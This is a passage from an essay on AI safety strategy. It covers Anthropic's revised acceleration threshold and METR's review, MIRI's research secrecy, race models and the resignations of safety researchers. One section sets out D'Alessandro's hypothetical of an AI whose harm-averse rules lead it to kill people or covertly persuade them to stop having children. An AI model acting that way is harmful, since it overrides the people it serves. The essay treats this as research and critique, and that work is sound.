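METR's broader study, published the same day, estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the study's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

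Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

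### Expected and observed danger

One good reason to count expectations when deciding whether a threshold has been met is that evidence can arrive late. If research doubles in speed but the evidence takes six months to appear, a company that waits for it will make a year's worth of progress at the old rate before responding. Declaring a threshold met too early also seems better than declaring it too late.

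But an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Its forecasts can also change quickly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's spring 2026 estimate that doubling overall progress by making researchers more productive would take about ten times the improvement it was then seeing. By November, Anthropic expected the doubling. Either AI's contribution had grown very fast or one of these judgments was badly wrong, and the public can't tell which.

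METR could eventually help with this. It lists Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the evidence it was not allowed to discuss. If METR kept those forecasts and compared them with the results a year later, they would work much like a pre-registration.

It is also unclear how much follows from meeting the threshold. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and tougher tests of its safeguards, and it must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on a model that meets it. It has to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor or when all of them have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. By November the threshold was fairly precise, but Anthropic was still evaluating the implications, and much of its response remained undecided.

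### Whether rewriting the threshold defeats its purpose

Scientists may depart from a registered plan if they say so and explain why, and readers trust the change more if the scientists made it before seeing the data. The April 2026 clarification passes this test easily, because the old wording could be read in two ways. The changes of May 2025 and February 2026 are harder to defend, because each relaxed a demanding commitment when it was about to apply or might soon apply.

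Anthropic's argument for the February change may be correct. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". A pause by one company can also fail if its rivals carry on. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments nobody will follow. I think this justifies changing the promise, but it doesn't justify having made the promise in that form. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and it could have written an exception for this situation into the first version.

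The change also did harm that better wording can't undo. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that it broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. He would like developers to honour thresholds even when the model seems harmless.

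Keeping a threshold as written can be better than rewriting it after it is crossed, even though some thresholds are badly designed. Suppose three of every ten crossings are false alarms. A company that correctly identifies all three, but also wrongly dismisses four of the seven real alarms, will rewrite the threshold seven times and be wrong in four of them. If it kept the threshold every time, it would be wrong three times, so it would do better if ignoring a real alarm is worse than obeying a false one.

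A less rigid rule would apply any new threshold only to models whose training had not begun, and would require the company to publish how each current model scored under both the old and new versions. Anthropic's board already has to approve changes, after consulting an independent trust, but the chief executive and another member of staff propose them and also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. An outside reviewer can disagree. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, but METR cannot overrule the company.

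Even a commitment that its author can rewrite is better than none. Critics could object to Anthropic's February change because they could compare the old text with the new. GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, a risk that would fit well in a register of possible backfires. Anthropic could have said in advance, for example, how it would respond if, within a year, two other frontier developers dropped a promise to pause and cited its change.

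### When opponents can read the list

Opponents can learn from an honest entry how to make the plan fail. If the group with the adverts publishes its fear of seeming to exaggerate, a lobbyist knows which accusation to spread. The promise to stop is an even bigger opportunity, because anyone who can push support down by five points for a few weeks can end the campaign.

The group can keep the entry secret and still prove later that it did not change the text. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing even one letter of the file would produce a different string. The file should also contain some random characters, so that an opponent cannot work out the text by testing guesses against the string. However, the group could register ten contradictory entries and later reveal only the one that made it look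 good. Leaving a single entry with the judge prevents this, and the judge can also look into whether somebody deliberately caused the fall.

Secrecy is less necessary once a weakness has been fixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's risk report, says the company disclosed there that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. Attackers gain little from reading about a closed gap, while other developers can check whether they have the same one.

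Evidence of accelerating research is harder to disclose safely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. If so, publishing evidence that AI is advancing dangerously fast could make it advance faster. But a company that only wanted to keep its methods from competitors could give the same reason. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether they affected its conclusions, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

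## When caution, delay and silence cause the harm

Most of the defenses described so far involve restraint: avoiding drastic means, waiting before taking a step that cannot be undone, and keeping a dangerous idea private if colleagues object to publishing it. But silence or delay can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

Harm caused by caution is hard to notice. According to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year. If the ban delayed a vaccine by ten years, and that vaccine would have prevented one in five of these deaths, the ban led to a million deaths. Newspapers would have named ten volunteers killed in a trial, but nobody can identify the people a vaccine would have saved.

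### What MIRI's secrecy cost

In November 2018 MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless somebody explicitly decided to release it. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI's researchers wanted to become less confused about basic ideas, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal, and could not predict where a new insight would lead. An insight would be safe to publish if it resembled interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster. But it might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning.

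MIRI also thought secrecy would help its researchers think. They reported shying away from ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and their brainstorming went further at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Soares expected substantial drawbacks, because recruits and donors would see less of MIRI's work and outside scientists could not give feedback on it, but he thought the policy would speed up the research overall.

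Some of these harms were slow to appear, if they appeared at all. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) said that recruitment was paying off and that the institute would probably hire six to eight people by the end of 2019. But MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said that the institute had made less progress than expected and had decided to scale the research back. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* reported Soares as saying that the research had "largely failed". It also described the institute's finances as good, so a shortage of money was probably not the problem.

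Lack of criticism might have caused harm. Suppose a research programme has a serious flaw, and each person who studies it has a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw. Five insiders would have a 23 percent chance of finding it, and adding 30 outsiders would raise that to 83 percent. However, Soares thought most outsiders misunderstood MIRI's papers. If each outsider had only a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw, adding them would raise the overall chance to only 43 percent. Outsiders would be more useful than this suggests if the insiders tended to make the same mistakes, which is likely in a group that hired people for their similar taste in research.

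None of this shows that the secrecy backfired. Most attempts to find new foundations for a science fail, and this one might have failed even if MIRI had published its work. The secrecy also makes the policy hard to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether MIRI hid anything dangerous or which of its failed ideas to avoid repeating.

Researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Grace describes how physicists who feared a German atomic bomb sometimes sent papers to journals to prove they had been first, but asked the journals to delay publication. One of them, Leo Szilárd, also suggested circulating important papers to a small group and offering funding to scientists who gave up public credit. Some of this secrecy probably helped. German physicists had wrongly rejected graphite, which was partly why Germany needed Norwegian heavy water, and the Americans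 had not published the measurements that would have corrected the mistake. Credit for unpublished work could also have helped ACS, the group that had trouble raising money after keeping quiet about ways to improve language models.

### The years without a campaign

MIRI kept particular results private, but much of the field also avoided the strategy of actively slowing AI down. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote that the people around her had long dismissed the idea. She said they were willing to spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it delusional to try to persuade large numbers of people not to build a dangerous one.

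Many of their reasons were fears of backfire. They worried that regulation might slow the United States and leave the lead to somebody worse, or that campaigning might turn AI researchers against the safety community. Some people also associated slowing AI with sabotage or terrorism and stopped thinking about it, although it could mean something as ordinary as moving research money from one kind of AI to another. Grace was unsure whether any particular attempt to slow AI would be good, but she objected that people had rejected the whole category without much thought.

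Fear of losing a race is the most important of these reasons, and Grace used simple games to examine it. You and a rival each have 10 units of value, and whoever builds advanced AI gives up 1 unit. If only one side builds it, that side takes everything the other has. But if either side builds it, a catastrophe may destroy both sides' 10 units. The table gives your expected gain, followed by your rival's.

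| Who builds | No risk of catastrophe | 50 percent risk | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only you | +9, −10 | −1, −10 | −11, −10 |
| Both | −1, −1 | −6, −6 | −11, −11 |

With these payoffs, each side does better to build if the risk is below 45 percent and to hold back if it is above 90 percent, regardless of what its rival does. Between those levels, each side does best by matching its rival. At a risk of 50 percent, holding back is the better choice only if a side is at least 80 percent sure that its rival will hold back too. Neither side is likely to be that confident if nobody is discussing restraint, so avoiding the subject can help cause the race that people fear.

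Grace says the numbers are invented, and the real choice includes more options than building or not building. In one of her more detailed models, a rival puts all its effort into building AI quickly, and you can lose the race by working on safety instead. Working only on safety is still your best choice in that model, because the rival benefits from half of what you learn. Other plausible numbers give the opposite answer, but the models show that "someone else will build it" doesn't settle the question by itself.

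It is harder to say whether the long reluctance to campaign did harm. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, reports that safety advocates worked quietly in part because they feared publicity might start a race, and concedes that this fear was reasonable. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, spread warnings about AI and helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. A louder campaign in 2014 might have inspired more such companies.

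By 2022, however, several companies were already racing, so silence could no longer prevent a race. Waiting had also become more harmful. Transformer argues that the quiet strategy left a gap that lobbyists, populist politicians and violent individuals filled. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI campaign funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Safety advocates would not have faced an opponent like that in 2016, but they would also have had no ChatGPT to point to, and might have exhausted the public's patience by warning about a danger that seemed imaginary. The case that delay did harm is therefore much stronger for the last few years before 2023 than for the whole period.

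### Warnings that sound too mild

Someone who speaks up can still leave listeners less worried than they should be. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner where he urged other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start within three years.

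Soares thinks the same timidity damaged SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to say openly that AI might cause human extinction. He points out that Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance later talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He thinks this was a natural conclusion because people who expect AI to kill everyone would usually ask for stronger measures than annual reports.

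How much a mild request misleads depends on what listeners expect. Suppose a legislator thinks a group is equally likely to be terrified or only slightly concerned, and expects 20 percent of terrified groups and 80 percent of slightly concerned ones to ask for something mild. After a mild request, the legislator will think there is a 20 percent chance that the group is terrified. If the legislator knows that terrified groups often moderate their requests to win votes, and expects 80 percent of them to do so, the estimate stays at 50 percent. So understatement does the most harm with listeners who don't know the tactic, though those who do may trust the group less for using it.

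One of the bill's drafters, a friend of Soares, drew the opposite lesson from the veto, that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares admits that both explanations fit what happened. A commenter under *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since AI companies and investors had lobbied against even the weak one. Soares replied that he remembered expecting blunter wording to make the bill less likely to pass but to improve the public debate, though he said this could be hindsight.

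His main evidence that bluntness works is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised the book strongly. But few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and most people in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book only in private. This shows that a blunt message can win over influential people, but not whether a milder book would have done better or worse. The endorsements surprised the drafter, who was still unsure whether SB 1047 should have been bolder, because what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

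Another objection is that a campaign to stop AI could succeed in a harmful way. A commenter who put the risk nearer to 25 percent than 90 compared it to the Iranian leftists who said that the Shah's regime had to end. They were right about the regime but did not want what replaced it. The difference between 25 and 90 percent can determine whether a halt is worth attempting, though Soares thinks people get too absorbed in it when they could agree that the race is reckless. Suppose a well-managed halt would reduce the risk to 10 percent. If the risk is 25 percent now and a botched halt would raise it to 40, a halt needs at least an even chance of going well to be worth attempting. If the risk is 90 percent now and a botched halt would raise it to 95, a 6 percent chance is enough.

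People with different estimates can therefore have good reasons to ask for different things, but this doesn't justify hiding the estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is 25 percent can say so plainly and explain which kinds of halt they would oppose. Soares asks for frankness about content, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can put people off. Another commenter wanted to morally stigmatise people who work in the AI industry, which goes well beyond stating a fear plainly and seems much more likely to provoke retaliation.

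### What happened when people spoke plainly

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023. Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* puts policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that the institute had lost hope of solving alignment in time but had gained some hope of an international agreement to halt frontier development. A commenter on the update predicted that MIRI would have little political influence and would only discourage people from technical research.

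MIRI has at least gained some attention. In February 2026, Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, according to Transformer, though a meeting does not amount to a change in policy. In March, Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco against the AI race, but it drew a couple of hundred people at most.

By then many Americans disliked AI, though probably not because they feared extinction. Transformer reports an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 survey that the article also cites, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group, behind issues such as job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. So plain talk about extinction did not stop the public from worrying about AI, but there is little sign that it made extinction a priority.

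Advocates cannot take all the credit for the public's unease, because AI was improving and spreading at the same time. Bourgon acknowledges in the update that developments such as the release of ChatGPT made extinction easier to discuss. Grace's essay appeared three weeks after ChatGPT, which may have contributed more than her arguments to the growth of campaigns to slow AI in 2023. The public's main worries also suggest that AI itself caused some of the unease, since people who lose work or live near a new data centre don't need a campaigner to tell them about it. Soares replies that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that frank advocates helped to change minds in Washington. Both influences probably mattered, since advocates could point to AI's new abilities and explain what they might lead to.

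Comparing countries could help separate the effect of campaigns on public concern from the effect of new models, because new models reach many countries at about the same time but campaigns do not. A Spanish commenter on Soares's essay reported that hardly anyone in Spain had heard the arguments about AI risk. If concern about extinction had risen by 20 percentage points in the United States and 14 in Spain, American advocacy might account for about 6 of the 20 points. Other differences between the countries could also explain the gap, so researchers would need to compare many countries or regions.

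Public concern is also tempting advocates to understate their fears again. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about AI, told Transformer that extinction is his main worry but that advocates have to take "side roads", such as data centres and child safety. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would drop extinction altogether. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress will act on AI anyway and that unorganised causes will be left out. An alliance over data centres doesn't have to mislead anyone if the partners know each other's main fears. But an advocate who mainly fears extinction and mentions only data centres is doing much the same as the dinner guests who mentioned only Iran.

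### Restraint that others can rely on

Some people opposed campaigning because they saw it as a betrayal of AI researchers, many of whom were their friends. Grace objects that this kind of cooperation is very one-sided, because safety advocates hold back their criticism while the companies keep building. A push for caution might also serve the researchers' own interests, since the median researcher in a survey she cites put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 percent.

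Restraint is easy to exploit if it never depends on what the other side does. Suppose a company gains 4 units by skipping a safety test and loses 10 if respected researchers criticise it publicly. It will run the test only if it thinks the chance of criticism is above 40 percent. If it knows that the researchers never criticise anyone, it will skip the test. The researchers could avoid this by announcing in advance what would make them speak out, such as a release without the promised tests.

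Predictability weakens only some defenses. A group that never lies gains trust because others can rely on what it says, and a group that never uses violence gives up very little, since violence would probably fail. Predictability is dangerous when a group predictably gives up a legitimate response that would have worked, such as objecting in public.

### When every action might do harm

Fear of backfire could in principle rule out acting at all, since almost any action might make matters worse. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill turned a similar thought into a formal challenge to deontology called the paralysis argument, which *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) summarises. The argument uses two common moral beliefs, that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them, and that causing a harm is worse than allowing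 it.

Suppose you drive to a shop and delay another driver by a minute. Because that driver gets home later, a couple conceive a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. You have helped to cause everything that child and all the child's descendants will suffer and do. Suppose this includes a million serious harms and 1.5 million benefits of similar size. If each harm counts three times as much as a benefit, the total is 1.5 million minus 3 million, or −1.5 million. If you stay at home, other people will suffer instead, but you will only have allowed it, so this reasoning implies that you should do as little as possible.

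Mogensen and MacAskill don't recommend this. They want deontologists to revise their principles or accept that improving the far future matters enormously. D'Alessandro prefers Charlotte Unruh's reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. Your drive changes who will suffer, but nobody has reason to expect to suffer more because of it.

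The same distinction applies to backfire. The possibility that a report will have bad effects nobody can foresee is no reason to prefer silence, because not publishing it could equally have such effects. But if the report explains how to make a virus more contagious, publishing it would increase a specific danger.

D'Alessandro argues that rules against harm may not make an AI system safe. Creating a person causes both pains and pleasures. If harms count for much more than benefits, and the pleasures of a typical life don't greatly outweigh its pains, then having children is wrong. An AI with this view might only refuse to help people have children. But it might also expect people to use it to fill other planets with new lives, and try to stop them. If it were willing to do wrong now to minimise its own future wrongs, it could decide to kill the ten billion people alive to avoid helping to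 create vastly more. If it refused to do any wrong, it might instead persuade people to stop having children, perhaps with superhuman skill.

D'Alessandro doesn't think every set of moral rules would favour extinction, and the argument assumes an AI that follows its principles wherever they lead. Most people who found that their moral theory favoured extinction would take this as a sign that the theory was wrong. An absolute ban on killing is not an easy fix, because it brings back the problem of what to do when an act has only a small chance of killing someone. Making harms count only twice as much as benefits would help, but the closer the two weights get, the more the theory resembles consequentialism. D'Alessandro recommends putting safety before morality where the two conflict, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but cannot reverse extinction.

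In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias, an excessive attachment to the way things are. If someone thinks increasing something would be bad, they should also consider whether reducing it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the present level is about right. If they can't, they may be showing status quo bias.

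The attitudes Grace described closely fit this pattern. Many people in AI safety thought it wrong to speed AI up but also rejected trying to slow it down. Presumably few of them believed that the pace set by investors and chip makers happened to be the best one. They could still pass the test by arguing that a slower pace would be better but that trying to slow AI down would make too many enemies, since Bostrom and Ord accept that the downsides of making a change can justify leaving things alone.

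A second version of the test can check that answer. In Bostrom and Ord's example, a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people use gene therapy to cancel the effect. When the chemical later disappears, the therapy leaves them more intelligent than they were originally. If they would not want to undo it, they apparently think that higher intelligence is better. Similarly, suppose a new chip was about to speed up AI, governments imposed limits that kept the pace unchanged, and the chip then turned out not to work. The limits would now make AI progress slower than it was originally. Someone who would want to keep them prefers a slower pace, and objects only to the difficulty of getting there. The test doesn't show how great that difficulty is, so that question still needs an answer.

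### Telling useful caution from harmful caution

Caution is more likely to be useful if people can say what harm it prevents, if they can still act later, and if something will make them reconsider. The table applies these conditions to the three main cases.

| Sign of useful caution | MIRI's secrecy | Reluctance to campaign | Mild warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can name the harm they want to avoid | Yes, an insight that speeds up AI | Yes, but few people examined how likely it was | Yes, losing a vote or seeming extreme |
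| They can still act later | Mostly, though others lose time to build on the work | Less so each year, as the industry grew | Partly, but a sudden change of message looks suspicious |
| Something will make them reconsider | No fixed date, but MIRI reviewed its progress within about two years | Apparently nothing, until ChatGPT and essays like Grace's | Very little, since a defeat can seem to call for even milder wording |

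By these signs, MIRI's secrecy was the most defensible of the three, even though the research failed, but an end date would have made it easier to defend. Under MIRI's policy, results stayed private unless somebody made a case for releasing them. A group could instead show a private result to two outside critics who promise not to share it, and set a date on which it will publish unless somebody makes a new case for secrecy.

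## When cooperation with AI developers causes the harm

Many of the people reluctant to campaign against AI companies worked with them instead. They took jobs at the companies, gave them money, sat on a board and, in a few cases, founded their own. They hoped to make AI development safer from the inside, but they may also have sped it up.

Supporters of cooperation point out that frontier developers have the most capable models and know the most about them. A researcher at one of these companies can test a safety method on a model that outsiders won't see for months, and can object to a reckless release before it happens. Supporters also argue that somebody will build these systems anyway, so it is better if some of the builders are frightened of them.

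Critics reply that talented people make a company faster, even when it hires them to work on safety. Legislators, customers and recruits also take their presence as a sign that they can trust the company. People who depend on the company have reasons to withhold criticism. And when people worried about AI start a new company, the existing ones face another competitor.

| | If cooperation works | If cooperation backfires |
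|---|---|---|
| Access | Outsiders learn important things and publish them | The company decides what outsiders may publish |
| Influence | The company accepts delays and costs for safety | The company drops safeguards once they become expensive |
| Criticism | Staff and partners criticise the company openly | They do so mainly after leaving |
| New companies | They replace careless rivals or make them more careful | They join the race and the others carry on |

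### Founders who feared AI

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped create Skype and who feared that AI could cause human extinction, also invested.

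Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed Elon Musk, a DeepMind investor. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. That December they and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, deliberately adding a competitor because they distrusted the company in the lead.

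In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money, since it would gain some influence over safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

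OpenAI says it received about $130 million in total donations as a nonprofit, nearly a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy's grant. But in 2019, with Karnofsky on the board, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. After that, Open Philanthropy's money hardly mattered. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year that Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it. Two years later she helped dismiss Altman, who returned within days. Safety-minded directors had gained legal power over OpenAI, but they could not make the dismissal last.

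The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its $124 million first funding round. He later said it was great to have a company focused on safety, but also described Anthropic as a case of proliferation.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build powerful AI, each of which can go faster by neglecting safety. Extra teams can make a disaster more likely, especially where taking risks matters more than skill. Suppose, for example, that a company skips a month of safety tests whenever it thinks a rival will probably release a model first. If each rival independently has a 20 percent chance of releasing one that month, the chance that at least one does is 36 percent with two rivals and 59 percent with four, so the company runs its tests when it has two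 rivals and skips them when it has four.

### Whether the companies would have arisen anyway

Much of the progress behind modern AI had nothing to do with fear of AI. Google started its Brain research team in 2011, a year after DeepMind was founded, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Large technology companies would surely have found commercial uses for this research.

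The worried founders probably did change the timing, though. In 2010 few investors would fund a company that openly aimed at human-level AI. OpenAI bet on very large language models earlier than its rivals, and Google had been testing a chatbot privately but released it only after ChatGPT succeeded.

They probably also changed how the companies treat safety. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After Anthropic published its policy of matching safeguards to dangerous abilities, the other two companies published similar ones. Executives who had never worried about AI might not have signed the statement or adopted such policies.

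Suppose the founders brought powerful AI four years closer, and their companies have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Without them, less worried companies would have led, and their chance of causing one would have been 30 percent if they had built powerful AI just as early. If each of the four extra years of preparation would have lowered that chance by 2 percentage points, it would have been 22 percent, and the founders did slightly more good than harm. If each year would have lowered it by 3 points, it would have been 18 percent, and they did more harm than good. Nobody knows these numbers, so people who agree on the history can still disagree about whether founding the companies was a mistake.

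The calculation also assumes that the worried founders replaced careless ones, but mostly they didn't. Google carried on after OpenAI appeared, as did OpenAI after Anthropic appeared, and Meta, Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies joined them. A careful company that joins the field without replacing a careless one speeds up AI development, so it has to make its rivals more careful to justify joining. The spread of safety policies suggests that Anthropic did this to some extent. But its rivals influenced it too, since it dropped its promise to hold back even if they didn't.

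### Resignations and replies in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. He said his colleagues could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped.

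Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that people had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the warning.

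Hubinger's reply is good evidence against the claim that working for a developer always silences people. Ngo had complained that he and other alignment researchers were much quieter when they worked at OpenAI. But such frankness need not harm a company much. If a senior employee can say that there is no plan and development continues as before, the company may even gain a reputation for honesty. The case for cooperation depends on whether people like Hubinger change what the company does, which outsiders can rarely see.

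Joe Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they believe less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton responded by joining METR, expecting little political will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what they are building.

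In October, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic that its "culture is broken". He had led the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he thought AI companies needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

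If Robinson is right, the charge of lending legitimacy applies to his reports. A careful report accompanied each launch and may have led readers to trust the launch more, even though the schedule left too little time to act on the findings. But without the reports, outsiders would have known less about the models' faults.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). Bengio admits that for years he believed whatever let him keep doing work he enjoyed, and he suspects that others are doing the same. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources. But he argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because safety work sometimes conflicts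 with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

The effect of leaving depends on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so his departure probably slowed Anthropic very slightly. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may develop models just as fast but less carefully. Suppose a safety researcher prevents 10 units of harm a year and a replacement would prevent 7. Staying prevents 3 units more than the replacement would, so the researcher should leave for any outside job that would prevent more than 3. If the company would leave the post empty, the outside job would have to prevent more than 10.

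Departures can also weaken the people who remain. Suppose managers will delay an unsafe launch if at least 20 researchers threaten to resign over it, and 25 would do so. Five of them can leave without changing the outcome, but if a sixth leaves, the launch goes ahead. But the threat works only if managers believe people would carry it out, so it fails if staff always find a reason to stay. OpenAI's employees forced the board to take Altman back by threatening to resign. AI researchers do not seem to have used the threat on that scale to stop a launch.

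Where people go after leaving a developer also matters. The Amodeis left one frontier developer and created another. Coxon left the industry altogether and gave up his equity to do so, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Bengio would like people to join nonprofits such as LawZero, which he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and which has more than $200 million in commitments from the governments of Canada and Germany. LawZero has no shareholders, but OpenAI didn't at first either, so anyone who joins should ask what would stop LawZero from taking on shareholders if it needed billions of dollars more.

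### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best recent test of what access can achieve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

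Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The company therefore wanted to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

METR based its main public measurement on an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Using the 1.9 estimate, that would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

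Outsiders could not have learned this from released models. As Mowshowitz points out, the scores of public models fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, but the scores of unreleased models do not. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so access changed the minds of people who already followed the subject closely.

Access also revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two. In the private version, it said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

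In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for counting a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and added that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk anyway. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

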